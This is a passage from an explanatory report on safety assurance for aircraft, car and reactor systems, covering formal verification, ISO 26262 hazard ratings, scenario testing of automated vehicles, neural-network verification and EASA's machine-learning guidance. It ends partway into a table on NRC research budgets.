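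*Formal Analysis and Verification of Airborne Software Based on DO-333* (2020) covers more of the process for a single program, the level A software that calculates data such as airspeed from an aircraft's sensors. The researchers modelled its requirements mathematically, proved properties of the C code, and used another analyser to look for run-time errors. This work and ordinary review together revealed 16 errors. The result shows that the methods can find mistakes in realistic software, but not how many of them normal testing would have caught.

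### Who checks the checker?

A bug in an analyser could make it report a dangerous program as safe. If engineers have dropped the tests that might have exposed the danger, it may go unnoticed. Aviation therefore requires tool qualification, which means evidence that a tool is reliable enough for the job it takes over. The 2011 revision included a separate document on this, DO-330. The requirements are stricter for a tool that could insert an error into the aircraft's software, such as a code generator, than for one that could only fail to detect an error.

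Qualification can be expensive for toolmakers, and requiring it can keep good research tools out of use. Wassyng and colleagues complain that most authorities won't let a tool be the only means of doing a safety-critical task unless its developers have qualified it to the same level as the software. They suggest backing up an unverified theorem prover with a second one, which helps most when the two share little code. Another option is to separate finding a proof from checking it. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but Brown and colleagues note that a computer can usually check a finished one easily. A small checker is also easier to trust than a large program that searches for proofs.

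The compiler is a harder case because its output runs on the aircraft. CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed in France, comes with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program specifies. That proof could supply the link DO-333 requires between source and machine code.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a tool that generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. The paper reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler tested crashed or silently produced wrong code at some point. In CompCert, the tool found wrong-code errors only in parts that the proof did not cover. After CompCert's developers fixed these, testing that used about six years of processor time found no more.

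This result is some of the best evidence that proof prevents faults in practice, because the researchers were looking for faults and found them in every other compiler they tested. It also shows where to look for the faults that remain. CompCert's proof relies on mathematical descriptions of the C language and the processor, and if a description is wrong, the machine code can be wrong too.

### Wrong requirements and missing hardware

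A proof that software meets its requirements doesn't help if the requirements are wrong. Brown and colleagues write that most software errors now come from requirements rather than code. Writing requirements mathematically can expose contradictions and missing cases, but someone still has to compare the mathematical version with what the engineers meant. Kelly complained that the Darlington team concentrated on meeting the requirements and lost sight of what the system was for.

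Kelly also listed things that the Darlington proofs ignored, including the compiler, the timing and the kernel (the basic software on which the second system's program ran). Later tools can deal with some of these, as Airbus's analysers cover timing and CompCert covers most of the compilation. But these tools add a model of the processor, which engineers can check only by testing the real processor.

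Cost has discouraged many firms. Cousot (2020), in *Is Static Analysis Successful?*, describes proof methods as slow and dependent on specialists, who must change their proofs whenever the program changes. Cousot has an interest in the comparison, having helped invent the more automatic alternative. But the *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, which questioned 31 people at nine American aerospace organisations, also found training to be a major concern. The organisers mostly chose people known to be interested in formal methods, so firms that had never considered these methods may face other obstacles.

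Uptake of formal methods may be higher than it looks. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, an account of trials at Rockwell Collins, points out that some of the techniques now go by other names, such as model-based development, and that companies have little reason to publicise them. Darlington's reputation for high cost has probably reduced uptake somewhat. Lawford and Wassyng write that people often cite that cost to dismiss table-based methods. Craigen and colleagues blamed most of the cost on doing the proofs by hand and learning a new technique, and thought existing tools could have reduced it.

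### Proofs written by AI

Language models may reduce the work of proof much further. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that a computer could check. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, whose tools do much of the proving automatically. They succeeded on 44 per cent in Verus, a tool for the language Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean, where the author usually has to supply more of the proof. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best success rate had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year.

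In this arrangement, nobody has to trust the model, because a separate checker rejects bad proofs. An applicant would need to qualify the checker but not the model. Models could also redo proofs after each change to a program, which would remove much of the expense that Cousot describes.

Staffing at Darlington gives a rough idea of how much labour this might save. At most three people wrote the mathematical requirements for the first shutdown system, while as many as 30 worked on the whole verification. But the benchmark supplied the specifications and mostly used short programs, so its results are weak evidence about the cost of certifying a complete flight control system. If a model writes the specification as well, it may leave out a requirement or state it too weakly, and the checker will still accept a correct proof that the program meets that flawed specification. Engineers would still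 have to read the specification as carefully as the analysts at Darlington read their tables.

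## Car safety standards and scenario-based testing

An airliner's designers can list most of the conditions that its software has to handle. This is harder for car designers, because cars encounter cyclists, animals, fog and other people's mistakes. The difficulty has led to two lines of research. One helps engineers judge how dangerous a malfunction would be, and so how much evidence they need about it. The other collects traffic situations for testing self-driving cars.

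### The law and the industry standard

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, while Europe and Japan require type approval before a model goes on sale. A briefing from the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), explains that American federal standards must also be specific and objective. Stopping distance and headlamp brightness are easy to test against such standards, but nobody has an equally simple test of whether a computer drives sensibly.

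Two UN treaties reflect this difference. Members of the 1958 Agreement recognise one another's type approvals. The United States belongs only to the 1998 Agreement, under which governments write common technical rules and each country decides how much to adopt.

ISO 26262, an industry standard dating from 2011, covers functional safety, meaning freedom from unacceptable risk caused by malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Neither treaty makes it compulsory, but carmakers' contracts require suppliers to follow it. A firm that ignored it would struggle to defend itself in court after an accident, and approval authorities commonly accept work done to the standard as evidence that complex electronics are safe.

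### Rating a hazard

Suppose a fault makes a car brake as hard as it can on a motorway, with another car close behind. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate this hazard on three scales. *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) describes these scales in detail.

| Rating | Scale | Unintended full braking |
|---|---|---|
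| Severity | From S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries) | S3, because the car behind could hit at high speed |
| Exposure | From E1 (less than once a year for most drivers) to E4 (almost every drive) | E4, because many people use motorways daily |
| Controllability | C1 if at least 99% of people could avoid harm, C2 if at least 90% could, C3 if fewer could | C3, because the driver behind has very little time |

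The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. The standard gives a table for this, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes a shortcut of adding the three numbers. A total of 7 means level A, 8 means B and 9 means C. The braking hazard scores 10, which means D. Below 7, the firm's ordinary quality management (QM) is enough.

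Small differences in judgement change the result. An engineer might think most drivers have another car dangerously close behind only about once a month and choose E3, which lowers the level to C. If the engineer also thinks nine out of ten following drivers would brake in time, controllability becomes C2 and the level falls to B.

The engineers next write a safety goal, for example that the car must never brake hard unless the driver or a working safety function calls for it. Every requirement derived from that goal inherits its level. At all four levels, the standard highly recommends testing software against its requirements and testing the interfaces between its parts. At C and D it also highly recommends checking that the code behaves like the design model. It highly recommends fault injection and MC/DC, the coverage rule from aviation, only at D. In fault injection, engineers deliberately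 cause a failure, such as a false signal from a wheel sensor, and check that the car doesn't brake. A firm that leaves out a highly recommended method has to justify what it did instead.

The level also affects the design. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) says that software at level D should have independent parallel redundancy to handle errors, while at level C it is enough for the system to degrade gracefully. Engineers may split a demanding requirement between two subsystems with lower levels, but only if the subsystems are independent. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed how easily separately written programs can fail to be independent.

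These ratings also raise research questions about how often drivers meet a given situation and what share of them can cope when the car malfunctions. The German car industry association, the VDA, gathered statistics on driving situations and published a catalogue of exposure ratings. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) cites this catalogue as a partial remedy for the standard's lack of a truly objective rating method.

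### Do engineers give the same ratings?

Khastgir and colleagues tested this with twelve people experienced in functional safety, eight of whom had taken part in international discussions of ISO 26262. In three groups of four, they rated the same two hazards for a small driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. They did this four times, with 25 minutes for each round. The organisers reshuffled the groups after the first and third rounds. Before the third round, they also handed out rules for choosing severity and controllability ratings from quantities such as speed and distance.

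| Round | Pod runs into a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes when it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1, without rules | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2, without rules | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3, with rules | Three different levels | Three different levels |
| 4, with rules | Still no agreement | A, A, A |

In the second round, one group thought the collision hazard needed no special safety work, while the other two rated it level C. Even the final agreement was partly accidental, because one group had rated the severity of unintended braking higher than the others did, but a lower rating elsewhere cancelled this out. The organisers gave no rules for rating exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4, but for the collision hazard, exposure varied more than the other two ratings.

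Twelve people are a small sample, a real project would take longer than 25 minutes, and controllability is hard to apply to a vehicle without a driver. But the exposure problem also affects other vehicles. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that exposure can mean either how often a situation occurs or what share of driving time it takes up. If a commuter drives one short stretch of motorway every day, their exposure to motorway driving would rate high by frequency but lower by share of driving time.

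*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much better agreement. It collected 3,000 cases from industrial projects, all about a car that accelerates or applies torque when it shouldn't. Two engineers independently reviewed each case and agreed about 90 per cent of the time. However, these engineers had trained together on the definitions and difficult examples, and were reviewing analyses that others had already written. The training and the narrow subject may explain the difference between the two results. Agreement also doesn't show that the engineers were right, and Khastgir and colleagues note that carmakers have a financial reason to prefer lower levels.

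Wu and colleagues also gave the cases to nine language models, including GPT-5.5. The models described hazards plausibly but rated them inaccurately. The best scored 0.261 on a measure that averages performance across the levels, where 1 is perfect. Asking models to write out their reasoning made one dangerous error more common. They dismissed 41 per cent of the hazards at levels A to C as needing only ordinary quality management, up from 15 per cent. Newer models may do better.

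### When nothing has broken

Now suppose the car's radar detects a metal sign bridge over the motorway and the software mistakes it for a stopped lorry. The car brakes fully, just as in the first example. But the radar, the wiring and the processor all worked as designed, so engineers looking for a malfunction would find none.

ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended functionality, deals with this kind of danger. Systems that rely on sensors to understand their surroundings can behave hazardously even without the faults that ISO 26262 addresses (ISO, 2022). Under ISO 21448, engineers look for conditions that trigger such behaviour, then improve the sensors or software, or restrict where the function may operate. They also have to search for hazardous situations they don't yet know about and show that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

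Warg, Skoglund and colleagues argue that the hazard analysis in ISO 26262 doesn't directly suit automated cars, partly because the number of relevant situations may be vast. An automated car's own decisions, such as slowing down in fog, also affect how often it gets into danger. If nobody is ready to take the wheel, engineers can't count on a driver to correct the car's mistakes.

### From recorded traffic to pass criteria

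PEGASUS, a German research project, tried to work out how to test such cars. It ran from January 2016 to June 2019, according to the *PEGASUS* page of the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Its 17 partners included Audi, BMW, Daimler, Opel and Volkswagen, suppliers such as Bosch and Continental, the testing company TÜV SÜD, and several small simulation and engineering firms. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) puts the budget at €34.5 million, of which the economics ministry paid €16.3 million.

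The partners chose scenario-based testing because they couldn't drive far enough to demonstrate safety on the road. PEGASUS (2019) calculated that it would take 6.14 billion kilometres of test driving to show that automated cars halved the risk of a fatal motorway accident. The partners therefore took one function, a highway pilot that drives on motorways but can hand control back to a person, and asked which situations it had to handle.

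A common manoeuvre shows how the method works. Another car moves from the next lane into the gap ahead, which engineers call a cut-in. They describe it in three stages, with invented numbers here:

1. **In words:** a slower car cuts in ahead of the automated car.
2. **As ranges:** the automated car travels at 80 to 130 km/h, the other car is 10 to 50 km/h slower, and the gap is 5 to 60 metres.
3. **As one test:** the automated car travels at 100 km/h, the other at 60, and the gap is 20 metres.

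Recorded traffic helps set the ranges and shows which combinations are common. A computer can then simulate thousands of tests. Elektroniknet's *Project Pegasus* describes how the partners fed data into a central database, ran most tests in simulation, checked the simulations on a test track, and also drove in real traffic. A final safety evaluation led to a recommendation on whether to release the function.

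Simulation results from different suppliers were not always comparable. ASAM (2021), a body that sets standards for simulation and testing, credits PEGASUS with encouraging a common understanding of how to describe roads and scenarios. Bosch's final report, *PEGASUS-Schlussbericht*, says the project developed a method for producing evidence for release. Authorities still had to decide how well a car must perform. Two German successors, VVM and SET Level, extended the work to city junctions and to simulation methods.

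Governments adopted UN Regulation 157 in 2020 for automated lane keeping, at first up to 60 km/h and later up to 130. It contains a numerical pass criterion for cut-ins. If the automated car is closing on the other at v metres per second, it must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is greater than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds.

The criterion assumes that the automated car brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If v is the closing speed in metres per second, the car closes another v²/12 metres before it matches the other car's speed. Without braking, it would close that distance in v/12 seconds. The extra 0.35 seconds allows for delay. In the 20-metre test above, the closing speed is 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, so the limit is about 1.3 seconds, or 14 metres. Because 20 metres is more than this limit, the automated car has to avoid a collision. If the other car had cut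 in only 10 metres ahead, a collision would not count as a failure.

The criterion applies only if the other car keeps a steady speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. Regulation 157 uses scenarios in much the same way as the German project PEGASUS, but it also draws on a Japanese model of how quickly a competent and careful driver reacts. This model helps authorities decide which collisions are preventable.

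### New duties to present a safety case

Writing a formula for every manoeuvre on every kind of road would take a very long time. The alternative is to make the manufacturer argue that its car is safe. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, does this for autonomous products. Developers write a safety case, and the standard gives them long lists of hazards and common mistakes to address. It doesn't set pass marks for driving. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that UL 4600 also requires developers to identify and document hazards, and that a hazard log helps engineers manage risk after a product enters service. UL 4600 is voluntary unless a contract or regulator makes it compulsory.

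The United Nations has taken a similar approach. On 24 June 2026, its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that these systems must be at least as safe as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, combine simulation with track and road tests, and monitor their cars in service.

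The rules come in two versions with the same technical requirements, as the security company AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026) explains. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to the 1998 Agreement and can work with either self-certification or type approval. UN Regulation 185 belongs to the 1958 Agreement, so members would recognise one another's approvals.

Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave members six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them do. A manufacturer seeking approval under it will then have to present a safety case to the authority.

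The draft global regulation also requires carmakers to submit a valid safety case, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). But the requirement applies in a country only after that country writes the regulation into its own law, and Sidley thought the United States would almost certainly not do so. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, possibly with a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until July 2027. American carmakers therefore have no federal duty to submit a safety case.

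Europe has also had its own approval rules for automated driving since 2022. An amendment in March 2026 began to lift a limit on production volumes, starting with automated valet parking. According to Europalov, a Norwegian site on European law, the European Commission wanted extra requirements for this use, including validation in selected scenarios, before allowing unlimited numbers. A car park is a sensible place to start because the car moves slowly and the range of situations is relatively small.

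The new UN rules contain few fixed tests. According to a report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the World Forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. This gives manufacturers room to use new technology, but authorities will need enough expertise to tell a good safety case from a bad one.

Officials are still working out how to do that. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a British paper from September that found that some requirements in Regulation 185 had no matching instructions for assessing them, and some assessments had no matching requirements. A workshop on putting the rules into practice first met on 15 October. That month, the European Commission included how to test whether a safety case is suitable in its list of testing issues for the next phase.

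### Situations missing from the list

The main weakness of scenario-based testing is that nobody can show the list of scenarios is complete. A car could pass every test and then encounter a dangerous situation that no one had thought to include. The experts who ranked the processes in reactor accidents faced a similar problem, but theirs was narrower because they were studying one accident in one type of plant.

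One response is to measure how well a collection of scenarios covers the traffic that researchers have recorded. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) tested this on highD, a set of German motorway traffic recordings. The researchers extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories and reached 100 per cent coverage under certain conditions. When coverage fell short, the measurements showed which data to add. But a collection that covers all the recordings could still miss situations that occur on the road, and the paper leaves the completeness of the data to future research.

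Others estimate how much data they need to catch a rare type of scenario. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) describes a method based on the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many random draws it takes to collect every item in a set. By the 3/r rule, if an undiscovered category makes up one in 10,000 scenarios, researchers need about 30,000 independent recordings for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Even with 200,000 recordings, they would have a 5 per cent chance of missing a category that makes up one in 67,000. They also have to assume how rare the category is without knowing anything about what they may have missed.

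Researchers can tag each recording by weather, road layout and manoeuvre, then look for combinations with few recordings. But experts choose the tags, so a situation that fits none of them won't appear as a gap. Clustering, which groups recordings by similarity, depends less on labels chosen in advance, but it can't group events that nobody recorded.

More varied data would help. The European SUNRISE project built a common interface for searching scenario databases held by different organisations. According to *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), SUNRISE's successor, SYNERGIES, is extending this to improve coverage and make the scenarios more representative. Sharing is most valuable for rare events, since one company may have recorded something that no other company has seen, but it helps less with situations that are rare everywhere.

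The UN rules add monitoring after approval, so that manufacturers can investigate dangerous events and update their hazard analyses. Waiting for crashes is a slow and harmful way to learn, so researchers need to find warning signs that appear before them. A European Commission presentation from October 2026 reported tests of possible warning signs on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, and time to collision scored 0.832. The records came from human drivers, but automated cars may give different warning signs before they crash.

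Manufacturers can also shorten the list of test scenarios by limiting where and when a car drives itself. The UN rules require them to describe this operational design domain, including the types of road, the weather and the other traffic the system can handle. Restricting a car to motorways in dry weather removes most cyclists and all icy junctions, but the car can still encounter a loose mattress, a deer or someone driving the wrong way.

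## Approving machine learning in aircraft and cars

Driverless cars rely on neural networks to recognise what their sensors pick up, and aircraft makers want to use networks for jobs such as detecting objects in poor visibility. Engineers train a network on examples instead of programming its behaviour step by step. Standards written for ordinary software don't suit such systems well, and in late 2026 the aviation industry was still drafting one for machine learning. Researchers have therefore had to develop safety evidence before regulators decided what evidence they would accept.

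### Code that reveals little about behaviour

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results, and passes the total through a function. One common function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives good answers on the training examples.

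Engineers can trace the code that runs a network back to its requirements, as DO-178 expects, but they learn little about the network's behaviour by doing so. The code is a short loop that multiplies, adds and applies ReLU, and it would look much the same whether the network steered an aircraft or sorted photographs. The behaviour depends on thousands or millions of weights, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement such as turning away from an aircraft straight ahead. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe these functions as inferred from data rather than hard-coded from requirements.

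Code coverage is even less informative. ReLU has one decision with one condition, whether the total is negative, so MC/DC only requires tests that produce both outcomes. In a network with hundreds of units, a single test will normally produce both positive and negative totals, so it covers nearly all the code but shows almost nothing about how the network will respond to other inputs.

### A table that needed too much memory

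ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers stored its advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory in certified avionics. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes how the developers explored replacing the table with a neural network, and then with 45 networks that gave answers faster. Together these need less than three megabytes.

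The system takes seven inputs. Two of them, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, determine which of the 45 networks to use. That network receives the other five: the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It then scores five possible instructions: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system chooses the instruction with the lowest score.

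The switch saved memory but made the system harder to check. Engineers can in principle check a table entry by entry, but a network also produces outputs for all the distances, angles and speeds between the entries, which nobody can test one at a time. Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues pointed out that this could not prove the networks free of dangerous outputs.

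### Splitting the cases

A tiny hypothetical network shows how a proof can cover every input. It has one input, x, between −1 and 1, and two ReLU units. The first unit receives x, the second receives −x, and the network adds their outputs. An engineer wants to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5.

Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so an analyser that only adds ranges gets a maximum of 2 and raises a false alarm. Splitting the problem into cases avoids this:

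- **If x is zero or more,** the first unit outputs x and the second outputs zero. The answer is x, which is at most 1.
- **If x is negative,** the first unit outputs zero and the second outputs −x. The answer is again at most 1.

Once each ReLU unit is fixed as on or off, the network does only linear arithmetic, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, can determine whether any input with those settings breaks the rule. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

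Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' tool, avoids most of the splits. It looks for a counterexample, an input that meets the stated conditions and breaks the rule. At first it treats each unit's input and output as separate numbers that need not match, so a unit might have an input of −2 and an output of 3. It then repairs these mismatches one by one, and splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing it five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of each number, and a unit whose input can only be positive, or only negative, needs no split. After Reluplex had split about a tenth of the units, the narrowed ranges often settled all the others. If every remaining case leads to a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the tool has proved the rule.

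One rule was that a network must never advise "clear of conflict" for a specified range of encounters with an intruder directly ahead. Reluplex proved that 42 networks obey this rule in a total of just under eight hours, with an average of about 1,240 splits per network. Earlier specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single layer of 10 to 20 units between input and output.

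For a rule about distant, slower intruders, Reluplex took about 110 hours to check 41 networks and ran out of time on four more. It also found that 35 networks broke a rule that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. They may well be right, but a regulator would need good reasons to drop a rule after the system had failed it.

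### Nine years of faster tools

Researchers now compare verification tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks within the limit of 116 seconds per check. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, needed about two seconds for many of them. Some of the original checks had taken days or never finished. Part of the speedup comes from graphics processors and part from better methods. The leading tools calculate tight bounds on each layer's output, and split cases only where those bounds don't settle the question.

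The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on five sets of checks.

| Network | Weights and other parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Aircraft component wear | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

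The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. The VGG-16 checks tested whether limited changes to particular pictures, in some cases to a single pixel, could alter the classification. The transformers were far smaller, but their internal calculations are harder to bound. The traffic sign result matters most for cars, since no tool in the competition proved that any of the traffic sign networks would keep recognising a sign under the allowed changes to the image.

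Verification tools also make mistakes. The organisers counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the tool that came fourth, and one from the winner. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer checks, but those checks are poor at exposing false proofs because their designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples.

The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, gave no incorrect answers in the main competition. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. An applicant would still have to qualify such a tool or use a separate checker. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, describes such a checker, which has been mathematically verified. The competition's organisers want every tool to eventually supply a proof that others can check.

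### Learning assurance in Europe

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began working with companies on machine learning before it had rules for the technology. According to Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*, a joint study with the Swiss company Daedalean produced the first proposed guidelines and defined a framework called learning assurance. The framework is meant to require evidence about the data and the training as well as the finished network.

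Part of that evidence concerns generalisation, meaning how well a network handles examples it has not seen. Statistics can put a limit on the difference. Suppose engineers test a finished network on n new examples, chosen at random from the conditions of use. With 95 per cent confidence, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by no more than

√(ln 20 / 2n).

About 15,000 examples bring this margin down to one percentage point.

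The examples used for training are much weaker evidence, because training chose the weights to suit them. A simple bound allows for this by covering every network that training could have produced. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights. If a computer stores each in 32 bits, there are 2⁴¹⁶'⁰⁰⁰ possible networks, and the margin becomes

√((416,000 ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n).

Engineers would now need about 1.4 billion examples for the same one-point margin. More refined bounds can reduce that number, but testing on a separate set of examples is usually more practical. Even then, a margin of one percentage point is far too large for a system that makes safety decisions many times an hour. Both formulas also assume that the examples represent real use.

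EASA's later research addressed that assumption too. Its Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project studied whether models generalise, whether data are complete and representative, and whether small disturbances change a network's outputs. In 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace published a report on using formal methods for learning assurance. Collins supplied the component-wear networks in the competition, partly to give verification researchers a realistic aviation problem.

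This work fed into a series of concept papers. The second issue, from March 2024, developed learning assurance further and extended the guidance from AI that assists people to AI that acts alongside them under human oversight (EASA, 2026). EASA then based its rulemaking on that issue, according to *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the agency's outline of the rulemaking task.

The first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, followed on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) lists AI assurance, human factors and ethics among the proposal's subjects. The proposal is generic, and EASA planned a second one in 2026 to adapt it to the rules for each part of aviation. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More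 AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was working towards this. EASA had published a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June.

EASA now suggests that authorities question applicants on these research topics, asking how they chose their data, whether the data are representative, and how they verified generalisation and robustness. The draft guidance has also influenced other research agendas. *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, by the NASA researcher Brat, goes through the first concept paper and identifies which NASA projects could help meet each part. This is a sensible way to prepare for a rule, but applicants who must demonstrate generalisation still need to know how much will be enough.

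### The aviation and car standards in late 2026

SAE International, an engineering standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE are developing aviation's main industry standard for machine learning, which SAE will publish as ARP6983 and EUROCAE as ED-324. The two organisations set up a joint committee in 2019. Its first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), described what a standard would need before engineers could put machine learning into safety-critical systems.

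The committee opened a draft for public comment in August 2025, when SAE International (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. That date has passed, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Reports with supporting information, example uses and an analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, are due in mid-2027. Applicants may therefore get the standard before the examples that explain how to apply it.

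The US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024, which distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn, and favours starting with lower-risk uses. The roadmap is a plan, so following it does not give an applicant an accepted means of compliance. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American report on research from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence.

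Carmakers already have published guidance on AI, ISO/PAS 8800, which appeared in December 2024. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards in systems that work as designed. Its subjects include safety requirements for AI components, the management of training data, and the argument that the result is safe enough. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard but must later confirm, replace or withdraw. Following it doesn't by itself get a car legal approval.

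### What engineers can argue now

The best candidates for approval are small networks that stay fixed after training and whose inputs have a clear physical meaning. Engineers can state rules for them in terms of distance, speed or temperature, and current tools can often prove that a network follows those rules or find cases where it breaks them. ACAS Xu can also be checked against the original table, which gives the intended advice for many situations. The component-wear networks are also suitable, but the 17 counterexamples show that a network can be easy to check and still be incorrect.

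A network can be proven to follow several rules and still not do everything it should. For this reason, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) refers to verifying "properties" rather than "specifications". The ACAS Xu checks also examine only one piece of advice at a time, so to show that a series of turns keeps two aircraft apart, engineers have to combine the network with a model of how the aircraft move.

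Cameras are a harder problem, because nobody can write a formula that describes every image containing a pedestrian. Researchers instead take a picture and prove that small changes to it won't change the system's answer. Such a proof doesn't cover a pedestrian in an unfamiliar pose or unusual light, so carmakers still depend on representative data, tests and monitoring in service for those cases.

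The software that runs a network can also behave differently from the mathematical version of the network. Computers round numbers, so two nearly equal scores can come out in the wrong order. Katz and colleagues limited rounding errors in Reluplex but could not guarantee that these errors never affected a result. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing network verification cannot rule out faults in the software. It provides 912 test problems, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters, for tools that analyse the code directly.

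### Did ACAS Xu keep research small?

ACAS Xu is still prominent in the field. The 2026 competition used the original checks and two new sets based on the same networks, and a fourth set included harder versions of some of these checks. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends Reluplex to a type of network common in image recognition, cites the success on ACAS Xu as a sign that the technique could work on real-world networks. The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, so that is a large step.

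But ACAS Xu probably wasn't the reason researchers concentrated on small networks. In the worst case, the number of combinations to check doubles with every added unit, so they would have had to start small anyway. In 2017 the ACAS Xu networks were about ten times larger than anything existing methods could verify. The fixed example also let researchers measure how much their tools had improved.

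The limits of the verification tools seem to have had more influence than ACAS Xu. For the competition, researchers used fewer layers in the vision transformers, which classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. They also replaced the main part of an object detector with a much smaller network. In a set of checks on chatbot safety, a language model converts each sentence into numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters then classifies those numbers. The tools verify this small network, but not the language model that supplies its input.

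## Who pays for safety research

A firm that wants approval for an aircraft, reactor or car normally pays to test that product. But some safety questions, such as how fuel behaves in an accident or how people get hurt in a crash, apply to many products. Regulators, industry groups, insurers and taxpayers all pay for research on these questions, and whoever controls the money strongly influences what researchers study.

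### Fees for the American nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gets most of its money from the companies it regulates. The law requires it to recover roughly its whole budget through fees, apart from some excluded activities. According to NRC's *FY 2001 Performance and Accountability Report*, licensees paid about $455 million that year. NRC's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* requests $892.3 million, of which fees would cover $756.2 million. Taxpayers would pay the rest, including the cost of preparing rules and methods for advanced reactors.

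An applicant pays the NRC by the hour to review its application. The NRC generally recovers the cost of research through annual fees, which licensees owe whether or not they have applied for anything. A plant owner who dislikes a study's question therefore can't withhold money from it. If the owners of the country's 95 operating power reactors split the whole 2027 request for research on operating reactors equally among the reactors, they would pay about $380,000 for each one.

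The table gives the NRC's budget for reactor research, including staff costs.

| Fiscal year | Operating reactors | New reactors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
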